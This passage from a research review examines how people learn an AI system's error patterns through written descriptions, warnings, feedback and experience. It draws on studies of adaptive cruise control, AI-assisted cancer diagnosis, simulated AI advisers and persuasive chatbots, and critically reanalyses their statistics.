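People in Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 experiments worked with the AI on only 15 or 20 questions per condition, too few to show what happens to a taught rule after weeks of use. Driving studies have run longer. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers three different descriptions of one system and tracked how their mental models changed as they drove with it.

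Adaptive cruise control holds the speed a driver has chosen and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. This kind of driver automation is very different from the AI advisers in the other experiments, because it controls the car continuously rather than offering answers for the driver to accept or override. Its makers can also list its main limits in the owner's manual, whereas the developers of a program trained on data often have to search for its error regions and may describe them badly.

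### One cruise control, three descriptions

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes an experiment in which 51 drivers, in three matched groups of 17, drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. All of them used the same cruise control, but each group read a different description of it beforehand. One group's description was correct, another's left out the problems they would meet, and the third's included extra problems that never occurred.

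While driving, everyone also worked on an unrelated visual task. A driver who expects trouble should neglect such a task for a while, so Beggiato measured attention to the driving by the rate at which people completed the task.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention in risky situations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the side task when a known problem might arise |
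| Problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after meeting the problem once |
| Extra problems added | Started lower, then rose steadily | Attention to the invented problems had dropped by the second drive |

The other two groups had each been given a different kind of wrong description, but with use their mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers who hadn't heard about a problem still had to run into it first. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a motorway the first encounter could be a crash, and a correct description is valuable mainly because it prepares the driver for that encounter.

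The drivers given the idealised description came to know roughly what the other drivers knew, but their trust in the system kept falling. Correctly informed drivers met the same failures and trusted the system more and more. Beggiato concludes that failures don't lower trust if people know about them beforehand.

Whether this matters for safety is less clear, since a driver can dislike a system and still take over at the right moments. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared how users and non-users of the system reacted when it failed. Drivers' mental models influenced their reactions. The study found no effect of trust, but with only 26 participants it could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the result is a reason to care more about what people believe about a system's failures than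 about how much they say they trust it.

### Warnings that fade

The invented problems tended to disappear from drivers' mental models, but true warnings can disappear in the same way. For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people who had never used cruise control drive a real car along the same route ten times in two months. All of them first read the owner's manual. The real limits they never encountered also tended to fade from their mental models.

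Suppose a car's manual warns of a situation that arises on one drive in 100. A driver has a 90% chance of not meeting it in the first ten drives, and a 37% chance of not meeting it in the first 100. If drivers forget the warning within a few weeks, most will have forgotten it before the situation arises.

Some fading is reasonable. A driver who has read that the system fails in tunnels, and has since driven through 30 without trouble, has good evidence that the warning was wrong or exaggerated. But a driver who hasn't been near a tunnel has just forgotten the warning, and a mental model questionnaire could show the same change in both drivers. For this reason, Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, for example on the car's display.

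The road study also gives a rough idea of how long learning takes when people start with a full description. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional change. The second drive therefore brings as much proportional change as the sixth to tenth drives combined, so most of the change comes early. All three measures had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours and 185 km. But every driver had read the manual first, so the study can't show how much time the reading saved.

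Beggiato advises including more information in descriptions because it is better in the long run: even the drivers given invented warnings ended up trusting the system. But that experiment tested a limited number of extra warnings, and people who see warnings constantly may start to ignore them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites this problem, known as alert fatigue, as a reason to keep descriptions few and short.

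### Warnings shown beside the case

Cabrera and colleagues tested what they call behavior descriptions, which are statements of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. Their participants, 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each did one of three tasks:

- They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was weak on reviews of under 50 words and on those with more than three exclamation marks.
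- They sorted satellite images into ten types. The AI mixed up clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses.
- They identified ten species of bird. The AI mixed up two species of wren and two of woodpecker.

In each task, a third of the people worked without AI, a third saw the AI's answer, and a third also saw a description whenever a case belonged to one of the weak groups. They might read that the AI was 20% accurate on this type of case, or that it confused these two birds 80% of the time. They saw each warning beside the case it applied to, like the on-screen recommendations in Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 experiments, so they didn't learn the error regions before starting.

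The AI was a simulation with fixed errors. Each person saw 30 cases, and the AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in the other. Its true accuracy was 73%, but Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used it that it was 90% accurate. Both AI groups heard the same figure, so the researchers argue that it shouldn't affect the comparison, but only one group also saw warnings that corrected it. The people without warnings were in much the same position as the drivers with the idealised description, and a group told the AI's true overall accuracy might have done better.

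The table shows how far accuracy rose above that of people working without AI. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary cases, AI only | Ordinary cases, AI and descriptions | All cases, AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 3 to 24 | 10 to 31 | 6 to 22 |
| Satellite images | 0 to 9 | 1 to 10 | No significant difference |
| Birds | Significantly higher | Significantly higher | 0 to 16 |

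People with the descriptions were more accurate than people without AI on two tasks, and on the bird task they also beat the AI alone, which is synergy. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had the AI without them, which is the comparison that isolates what the descriptions added. Each group had only about 23 people after exclusions, so the descriptions may have helped by an amount that the experiment was too small to detect.

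The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on them than people without AI, but those who also saw the description did not. The description's warning prevented this overreliance because people could already tell the two birds apart and only needed a reason to trust their own judgment.

On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help. They noticed the AI's mistakes on their own, so the warnings added little.

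On the hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A person who accepted the AI's answer on every unmarked review and reversed it on every marked one would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading the reviews. The participants had the information to do this, but they scored below the 73% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. An instruction to choose the other answer whenever the warning appeared would probably have helped them more than a percentage.

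Cabrera and colleagues also report that people with descriptions relied more on the AI where no warning appeared. This makes sense, because the absence of a warning suggests that the AI is probably right. But the evidence is weak. The midpoints of the two intervals for ordinary cases differ by about 7 points on the reviews and about 1 point on the satellite images, and neither difference was significant.

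Extra reliance is also safe only if the warnings cover most of the AI's errors. Here they covered 7 of 8, but the one teachable skill that Stringham and colleagues found for GPT-4o on school maths covered only 11% of its errors. People who were warned only about that skill and relied more on the AI everywhere else would be less alert to most of its mistakes.

### Did the descriptions speed up learning?

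Over the 30 cases, people with descriptions improved on two of the tasks. The fitted lines rose by 0.62 percentage points per case on the reviews and 0.31 on the birds, or about 18 and 9 points over the session. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people learn faster with descriptions.

The three tasks differ too much to support a single conclusion. On the reviews, both AI groups started at about the same accuracy, and the group with descriptions became more accurate than the other only gradually, perhaps because people needed practice using the warnings. On the birds, the group with descriptions was ahead from the start, and both groups improved at a similar rate. On the satellite images, it also started ahead but ended level with the people who had no AI. This resembles the cruise-control result, in which people given a description start ahead and others catch up through experience. Cabrera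 and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses, and a significant improvement in one group doesn't show that it improved faster than another.

People sometimes learned a better rule from using the AI than the descriptions gave. One person who saw only the AI's answers on the birds, without the descriptions, wrote that it was good at the main class but might get the subclass wrong. That pattern covers both groups the AI did poorly on. The descriptions named only two pairs of birds, so someone who relied on them alone might not have expected errors on a third pair.

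Descriptions of an AI's weaknesses may also help in dynamic control tasks, where a person keeps a changing system in a desired state and each action affects what they face next. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in such a task. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) found that making an automated aid more transparent did not significantly change any measure of performance when people used it to make decisions in a changing situation. People with the aid did better than people without it but worse than the aid alone. This result needn't conflict with that of Rieger and colleagues, because transparency can mean anything from showing an aid's reasoning to giving its error rate.

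### Knowing how a system works and knowing when it errs

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing how a system works prepares people for its mistakes. The study included 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces suggestions and how the program filters them. Each person then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job.

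When someone asked for help, the assistant usually offered five ways to continue the sentence. Rismani and colleagues put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of the five, picked at random. They expected people who understood the assistant better to accept fewer of these faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

A short quiz confirmed that people who watched the longer video learned how the assistant worked. But their letters contained 0.67 standard deviations more errors per word than the other group's, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

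Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people checked it less. The group that watched the longer video did rate it as easier to use, though this difference disappears after correction for the number of questions asked. It is a plausible account, but several things make the result itself uncertain:

- In a pilot with eight people, the difference ran the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked, and 22% for the others.
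- Ten of the 24 people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 in the other group. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this explained the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but the errors in the finished letters included ones that people had made themselves.
- The share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, which is the most direct measure of checking, did not differ significantly (p = 0.084).

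Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show that knowing when an AI errs is useless or harmful, because neither video covered that. A video could have said little about it anyway, since the mistakes were spread across suggestions at random, with no pattern to describe. The only useful warning would have been that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, and the only way to catch one was to read each suggestion carefully. Neither group learned from the videos that the assistant made mistakes, but everyone noticed this during the task.

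Knowing how a system works can sometimes help a person predict when it will fail. Someone who knows that a car's radar points straight ahead can guess that it may stop detecting the vehicle in front on a sharp bend. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of cruise control were better at overriding it than those who knew only the controls. A language model's errors are much harder to predict from its mechanism. Knowing that the model continues a text with likely words doesn't help a person identify which suggestion contains a wrong verb. An explanation of the mechanism can therefore make people feel better informed without helping them choose which answers to check.

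For writing tools, Rismani and colleagues would put less effort into longer explanations and more into features that prompt people to reflect or show the quality of a suggestion. Like Cabrera and colleagues' warnings, these features would appear as people make a decision.

### Learning from description and learning from experience

For decades, psychologists have compared reading about risks with experiencing them, mostly using gambles. In a typical problem, a person chooses between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Some people read these odds, while others are told nothing and draw from two unlabelled boxes as often as they like, seeing the result each time, before making a single choice for real money.

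People who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they choose, while people who draw samples give them too little. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) confirmed this gap across more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, though its size depended on the kind of problem. The largest cause was that people stopped sampling too early and never saw some of the possible outcomes. But a gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost perfectly.

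The effect of small samples should carry over to AI errors. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of one kind of case. Of the people who practise on ten such cases, 60% will see no errors and may conclude that the AI is flawless there and rely on it too much. After 20 cases, 36% will still have seen none. If the rest of the pattern also carries over, people who read that the AI is "wrong 5% of the time" will worry too much and override good advice. Frequent errors, such as Marvin's in the assembly-line game, shouldn't have these effects, because everyone soon sees some.

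In other ways, these gambling experiments are less like learning an AI's error pattern. Each box has one set of odds, and the person only has to estimate them. Someone learning an AI's error pattern also has to discover which features of a case matter, as Marvin's players did with shape and size, and then apply the rule to cases they haven't seen. The gambling experiments provide no evidence about how people do this.

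"Experience" in the meta-analysis was also closer to practice cases than to learning in use, because the draws were free and came before the choice that counted. In this report's terms, Wulff and colleagues compared two kinds of onboarding. They left out another version of the task, in which every draw pays real money, so people have to weigh learning more against earning now. A worker who learns an AI's errors on the job faces a similar tradeoff.

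The meta-analysis also included only studies in which people began with no information, so it can't show how people combine a description with later experience, as the cruise-control drivers had to do.

Klingebiel and Zhu offer a partly different explanation of the gap. People who read the odds get the true probability, while people who draw samples have to estimate it from a limited number of draws, so they have good reason to be less confident. In two laboratory studies and a review of earlier work, Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who sampled responded to this difference in confidence. Some of what looks like a bias toward one way of learning may therefore be a sensible response to weaker evidence.

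This matters for descriptions of AI errors because nobody knows an AI's true error rate in a region. Developers estimate it from test cases, just as users estimate it from experience. If an AI gets 2 of 10 test cases wrong, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If it gets 200 of 1,000 wrong, the estimate is still 20%, but the standard error is about 1 point. A card that lists only "80% accurate" would be the same in both cases. If the card also gave the number of test cases, users would know how readily to revise the figure when their own experience disagreed with it.

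## AI in training or in practice: novices diagnosing cancer

Unlike the cruise-control drivers, who already knew how to drive when they read about the system, medical students may use an AI while they are still learning to diagnose, so its output can teach them about both the disease and the AI. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave students an AI's markings during training, during diagnosis, during both or during neither. Their October 2026 revision, retitled *Tool and Trainer?*, adds a second experiment.

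### Four groups and 30 lung scans

The first experiment had 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, in four groups of 84. They were unlikely to have any skill at reading lung scans. All attended a one-hour lecture, then watched a 25-minute recorded workshop on real cases. For half the students, the workshop showed ten cases with the AI's markings, and the lecturer went through each marking.

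Everyone then judged whether the nodule (a small spot in the lung) on each of 30 chest scans was cancerous. Half of each workshop group did this with the AI's markings. These showed the nodule's outline, seven facts about it, such as its volume and density, and an estimated probability of cancer. Laboratory tests after surgery had confirmed that 15 of the nodules were cancerous. The other 15 had not changed significantly in three years.

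The researchers told the students that the AI could be wrong. They describe no feedback on the 30 scans, and they don't say whether the workshop revealed the true diagnoses.

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence. Students rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. They gained that many points if they were right and lost that many if they were wrong, so scores could range from −300 to 300. The ten best students won prizes averaging $28.

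| AI's markings | Accuracy | Cancers caught | Benign nodules cleared | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 79% | 57% | 77 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 75% | 67% | 98 |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 71% | 80% | 137 |
| In both | 81.3% | 83% | 79% | 160 |

Having the AI during diagnosis raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and having it in training raised accuracy by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). Students who had it in both phases gained 13.5 points. That is 2.6 points more than the sum of the two separate gains, but the standard error of that difference is 1.7, so it could be due to chance.

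Even the best group did not achieve synergy. If a rating of 50% or more counts as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%).

### Good advice and bad advice

He and colleagues also checked how often students disagreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI gave a probability rather than a verdict, so the researchers tried two cut-offs for counting that probability as a cancer diagnosis.

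| Cut-off for "cancer" | AI errors | Students' AI exposure | Overrode correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 30 | Diagnosis only | 22.8% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 5 of 30 | Training and diagnosis | 15.5% | 65.5% |
| 95% | 13 of 30 | Diagnosis only | 20.7% | 70.5% |
| 95% | 13 of 30 | Training and diagnosis | 18.6% | 81.2% |

With the 50% cut-off, students who had trained with the AI accepted more of its correct advice but were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. With the 95% cut-off, they rejected wrong advice 10.7 percentage points more often, and the difference in how often they accepted correct advice was no longer significant.

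The second result, which seems to show that training helped students spot the AI's errors, depends on an odd definition of an error. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 95% means that every rating in between counts as a diagnosis of "benign". The number of errors rises from 5 to 13, so at least eight of the 13 must be cancers that the AI rated in that range. A student who saw a rating of 80% and diagnosed cancer therefore counts as having overridden the AI, though most people would say the student followed it.

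If the five errors at the lower cut-off are still errors at the higher one, the other eight errors there are all cancers that the AI rated between 50% and 95%. On this assumption, students who had trained with the AI diagnosed about 91% of these eight correctly on average, while those who hadn't averaged 73%. These eight scans account for about four fifths of the accuracy difference between the two groups. The groups did equally well on the remaining five, where the AI was wrong by any ordinary reading.

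Training may therefore have taught students how to read the AI's numbers. Someone new to the system might see 70% and think the case is doubtful, when a nodule with that rating is usually cancer. That would explain why students who had the AI only during diagnosis caught fewer cancers than those who never had it. It is less likely that training with the AI made students better at the task itself, because those who had the AI only in training did not catch more cancers either. Knowing what a rating means is useful, but it is different from knowing where the AI errs.

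### Almost a test of when the learning happens

Unlike the Marvin game, this experiment has a group that learned about the AI beforehand. Students who had the AI only during diagnosis had to learn about it as they used it, while those who had it in both phases started diagnosis with ten cases' experience of it. The second group was 5.8 points more accurate, with an interval of 2.8 to 8.9.

The workshop also taught diagnosis. Students who had trained with the AI did 3.2 points better than the others even without it, so part of the 5.8-point gain must come from better diagnosis. In the formula for team accuracy, training changed both h, the chance that the person alone is right, and r, the choice to accept or override. Subtracting 3.2 from 5.8 leaves the same uncertain 2.6 points as before, the most that can be attributed to learning about the AI in this experiment.

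The rate of overriding wrong advice doesn't show whether students learned the AI's error patterns, because a person can override wrong advice without knowing anything about the AI. Students who never had the AI were right on 68% of scans. If they had been shown its advice and ignored it, they would have disagreed with about 68% of its wrong answers and 32% of its correct ones, assuming its errors fell on scans of ordinary difficulty for them. Students who had the AI only during diagnosis disagreed with 67% of its wrong answers and 23% of its correct ones. They used some of the correct advice, but they rejected wrong advice about as often as they would have if they had ignored the AI.

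He and colleagues attribute the results to better mental models, but they mean the students' understanding of the diagnostic task. Nobody asked the students which scans they expected the AI to get wrong. The ten workshop cases would also have taught the students little about the AI's errors, because an AI with 83% accuracy makes fewer than two mistakes in ten cases on average, too few to reveal a pattern.

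### What stayed after the AI was gone

The second experiment tested whether students learn the task by using the AI. Three groups of 80 students judged the last 15 of 30 scans without help. The group that never had the AI was right on 77.8% of these scans, and the group that had its full markings on the first 15 scans was right on 87.7%. The third group, which had seen only the AI's outline and probability in the workshop, was right on 82.4%.

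Students therefore learned more from using the AI than from training beforehand, but the groups differed in more than timing. The students who learned during use saw all seven facts about each nodule and had to make a diagnosis every time, while the workshop group saw less information and only watched. The AI was also absent from the scans used for scoring, so the scores measure skill at diagnosis and don't show whether anyone had learned when to trust the AI.

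An AI could also teach students to make its own mistakes, in which case students who had used it would tend to misdiagnose the same scans. He and colleagues tested for this by forming imaginary committees of three students who decide by majority vote. If three people are each right 77.8% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote would be right 87.4% of the time. Committees of students who never had the AI were right only 82.1% of the time, a shortfall of about 5.2 points. The shortfall was 2.6 points for students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans and 5.8 points for those who had seen it in the workshop. In the first experiment, too, students who had the AI only in training had the largest shortfall.

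These figures provide no evidence that using the AI spread its mistakes to students. Training with it may have made students' mistakes slightly more alike, but not necessarily more like the AI's. People who learn from the same ten examples may develop shared misunderstandings that did not come from the AI.

### An AI that taught its own mistakes

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark for some students, or light for the others.

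After a short practice, half of the students classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. The first ten samples included none of these, so that students wouldn't distrust the AI from the start. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without help. Five of these were exactly half dark and half light, so they had no correct answer.

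| Samples | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, with advice available to the AI group: errors | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, after the AI was gone: errors | 26% | 1% |
| All other samples with a right answer, after the AI was gone: errors | 0% | 2% |
| Half dark, half light: answered in the direction of the AI's mistake | 76% | 39% |

The AI's error region was very easy to describe, and the students already knew the rule that would have exposed it. Many still followed the AI's advice, kept making the same mistake when they worked alone, and extended it to samples the AI had never judged. On the other samples, students who had used the AI did slightly better than those who had not, so they also kept some benefit from it.

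These students learned the AI's mistakes as part of the task and did not learn which cases the AI gets wrong. Those who made the most errors also rated the AI as more accurate, which makes sense because someone who has adopted an AI's mistake no longer sees it as a mistake.

### Warnings about error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a message at the start could prevent this. They used the same task in three experiments, the first with university students and the other two with adults recruited online. In the first, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two, the message was a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the samples where the AI gave wrong advice.

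| Experiment | Message | People | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

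The results are less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. In the third, the warning had almost no effect while people were using the AI. Afterwards, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI, or from those who had used it without a warning. Vicente and Matute take the first comparison as a sign that the warning worked, but the second does not support this.

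The evidence is stronger when the three experiments are combined. In all three, errors after the AI was removed were 9 to 14 points lower with a warning. Pooling the published averages, with "20% wrong" as the warning in the first experiment, gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The warnings did not significantly change how people classified the half-and-half samples.

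Vicente and Matute advise developers to state an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this advice is weak, because a direct comparison of "20% wrong" and "80% correct" showed no significant difference.

Such messages have limited effect because people can judge the AI's overall reliability fairly well and still follow its bad advice. The AI was wrong on 16.7% of samples. In the first experiment, people who had read no figure put its error rate at 22% on average, which was closer than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they followed its bad advice the most. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates were about 20%, but they still accepted about a third of its wrong answers.

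None of the messages described the kind of sample the AI got wrong. In the first experiment, the AI failed when light cells slightly outnumbered dark ones, and in the other two it failed when dark cells slightly outnumbered light ones. A warning that described those samples would probably have helped far more, because people could have checked them against a rule they already knew.

General suspicion of the AI also didn't lower these people's accuracy, because they could do the task almost perfectly alone. The lung-scan students, by contrast, were right on 68% of scans without help, while the AI was right on 83%, so a warning that made them override it more often at random would have lowered their accuracy.

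### Does feedback explain the difference?

One group of students had better judgement after using an AI, and another had worse. Differences in feedback probably don't explain this. Feedback would soon have shown students that the AI was wrong about one kind of sample, but Vicente and colleagues gave none once the main task had begun, and He and colleagues describe none on the 30 scans.

The lung-scan workshop can't explain the difference either, even if it revealed true diagnoses. The students who improved most in the second experiment had seen no AI markings in their workshop, so it could not have shown them the AI's errors. They used the AI on 15 scans, then worked without it and did 10 points better than students who never had it. Vicente and colleagues' students went through almost the same sequence and did worse.

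Their starting skill is a more likely explanation. Suppose that after using an AI, a person gives the answer it would have given on a share m of cases and their own answer on the rest. With a for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's, their accuracy changes by

m(a − h)

This is positive when the AI is more accurate than the novice, as it was for the lung scans. It is negative for the tissue samples, where the students working alone were right 99% of the time and the AI 83%. In the AI's error region, the AI was always wrong (a = 0), so any imitation did harm.

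Imitation of the AI could produce both results. The lung-scan averages could even hide some errors that students copied from the AI, because they combine scans the AI got right with scans it got wrong. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the students who had used the AI reached 87.7% when working alone, more than the AI's own 83% in the first experiment. They had probably learned something from the measurements as well.

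Two other differences may have contributed. First, Vicente and colleagues told students nothing about the AI's accuracy, whereas the lung-scan students knew their AI could be wrong, and the warning experiments suggest that knowing this helps a little. Second, the simulated AI's mistakes followed a rule that people could pick up without trying. If a real AI's errors are scattered, students can't learn a wrong rule from them.

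*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people learn simple things from an AI more easily than complicated ones. 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate. After that, they took a test without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's classification.

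All three groups started out far too confident. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in every group, but this may just be from practice, since there was no comparison group that did the task without seeing the AI.

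The cautious probabilities also contained information about which cells were hard, but there was no sign that people learned it. They became less certain in general without getting better at matching their certainty to each cell. Even after 100 examples, seeing how unsure an AI is about each case may not teach people which kinds of cases to doubt.

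## Learning in use with and without feedback

The students who copied an AI's mistakes about tissue samples never found out which of their answers were wrong. People who see the right answer after each decision should be more likely to notice that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this outcome feedback matters when people discuss questions with a chatbot.

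### Five conversations with a chatbot

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had two options, and people in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with a chatbot and answered those questions again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI language model, to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, even if that answer was false.

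The chatbot built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. Participants who got feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

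The first experiment had 123 students, who all got feedback, and the second had 128, who got none. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to either talk to the chatbot or read a one-line hint from it. The fourth had 386 online participants and compared the chatbot with human advisers. Everyone who received advice in that experiment also got feedback. The table shows how many people switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

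| Experiment | Feedback | Confidence in own answer beforehand | Chatbot always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback followed a chatbot with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback. In the third experiment, the always-wrong chatbot did 10 points better than the always-right one, though that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

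In the first experiment, even with feedback, 61% of people sided with a chatbot that had been wrong on all four previous questions. Some of them would have switched answers anyway, because they had been very unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would switch by chance.

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was wrong for everybody. Of the people who had seen its perfect record through feedback, 67% gave up their right answer for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same chatbot without feedback. The difference is 29 points, with a standard error of roughly 10. People had learned from the feedback that the chatbot was reliable, which was true of everything they had seen, and this made them more likely to accept its first error.

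The chatbot's errors had no pattern, so these experiments test whether people learn an AI's overall reliability, not whether they learn an error region. Participants had no way to tell that the fifth question was different from the first four. Someone learning an error region needs the same feedback and also has to work out what the errors have in common.

### Trust that starts high

People trusted the chatbot from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, people gave way in 83% of their first disagreements with the chatbot, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Of those who had the chatbot, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI.

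Trust was already high, so a perfect record had little room to raise it, and the increase to 90% was not significant. The comparison is slightly biased against finding an increase, because the chatbot argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last one. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, the figure rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). They hadn't planned this analysis, and the increase was no longer significant when they used a broader set of first conversations. Bad records had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, people gave way to the half-right chatbot in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. For the always-wrong chatbot, the figure fell from 56% to 35%.

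People who begin with this much trust mostly need to learn from use when to withhold it, and to do that they have to find out about the AI's errors. In the second experiment, without feedback, people's willingness to defer to the chatbot did not change systematically over the conversations, regardless of the chatbot's accuracy.

The one-line hints, which named an answer without giving reasons, show that people can learn from a track record without any conversation. With feedback, 25% of people followed the hint on the fifth question if the earlier ones had all been right, and 6% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made people more likely to follow the chatbot in every group, but there was no clear sign that it helped them learn whether to follow it.

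### Noticing errors without distrusting the AI

During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with people who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, they followed an always-wrong chatbot as readily as an always-right one.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Ratings from the second experiment fit this explanation. Afterwards, participants rated how often the chatbot had said something incorrect, from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.0 for the always-right chatbot and 4.0 for each of the other two. Participants had some idea that the worse chatbots made more mistakes, but they didn't act on it.

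Other research has found that people can learn about an adviser without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found no consistent difference in trust between people who got feedback on advice and people who didn't. They propose that people can use agreement as a substitute for feedback. If you are usually right, an adviser who often agrees with you, especially when you are confident, is probably accurate.

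A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose a person is right with probability p on questions with two options, an adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%, so with enough questions they could tell the two apart. A person who is right half the time will agree with both advisers on 50% of questions, so they could not tell them apart however many questions they answered.

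Jones and colleagues deliberately put everyone in the second position. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence, and the chatbot agreed with two answers and disagreed with two, however accurate it was. The experiments may therefore understate how much people could learn without feedback in a field they know well. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so their own judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment in which people got AI recommendations without explicit feedback, also found no aggregate learning over time.

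Agreement between a person and an AI is even less useful for finding an error region. If they keep disagreeing about plants, either could be the one who is often wrong about plants. If they both make the same mistake, they will agree, and the person will take the AI's error as evidence that it is accurate.

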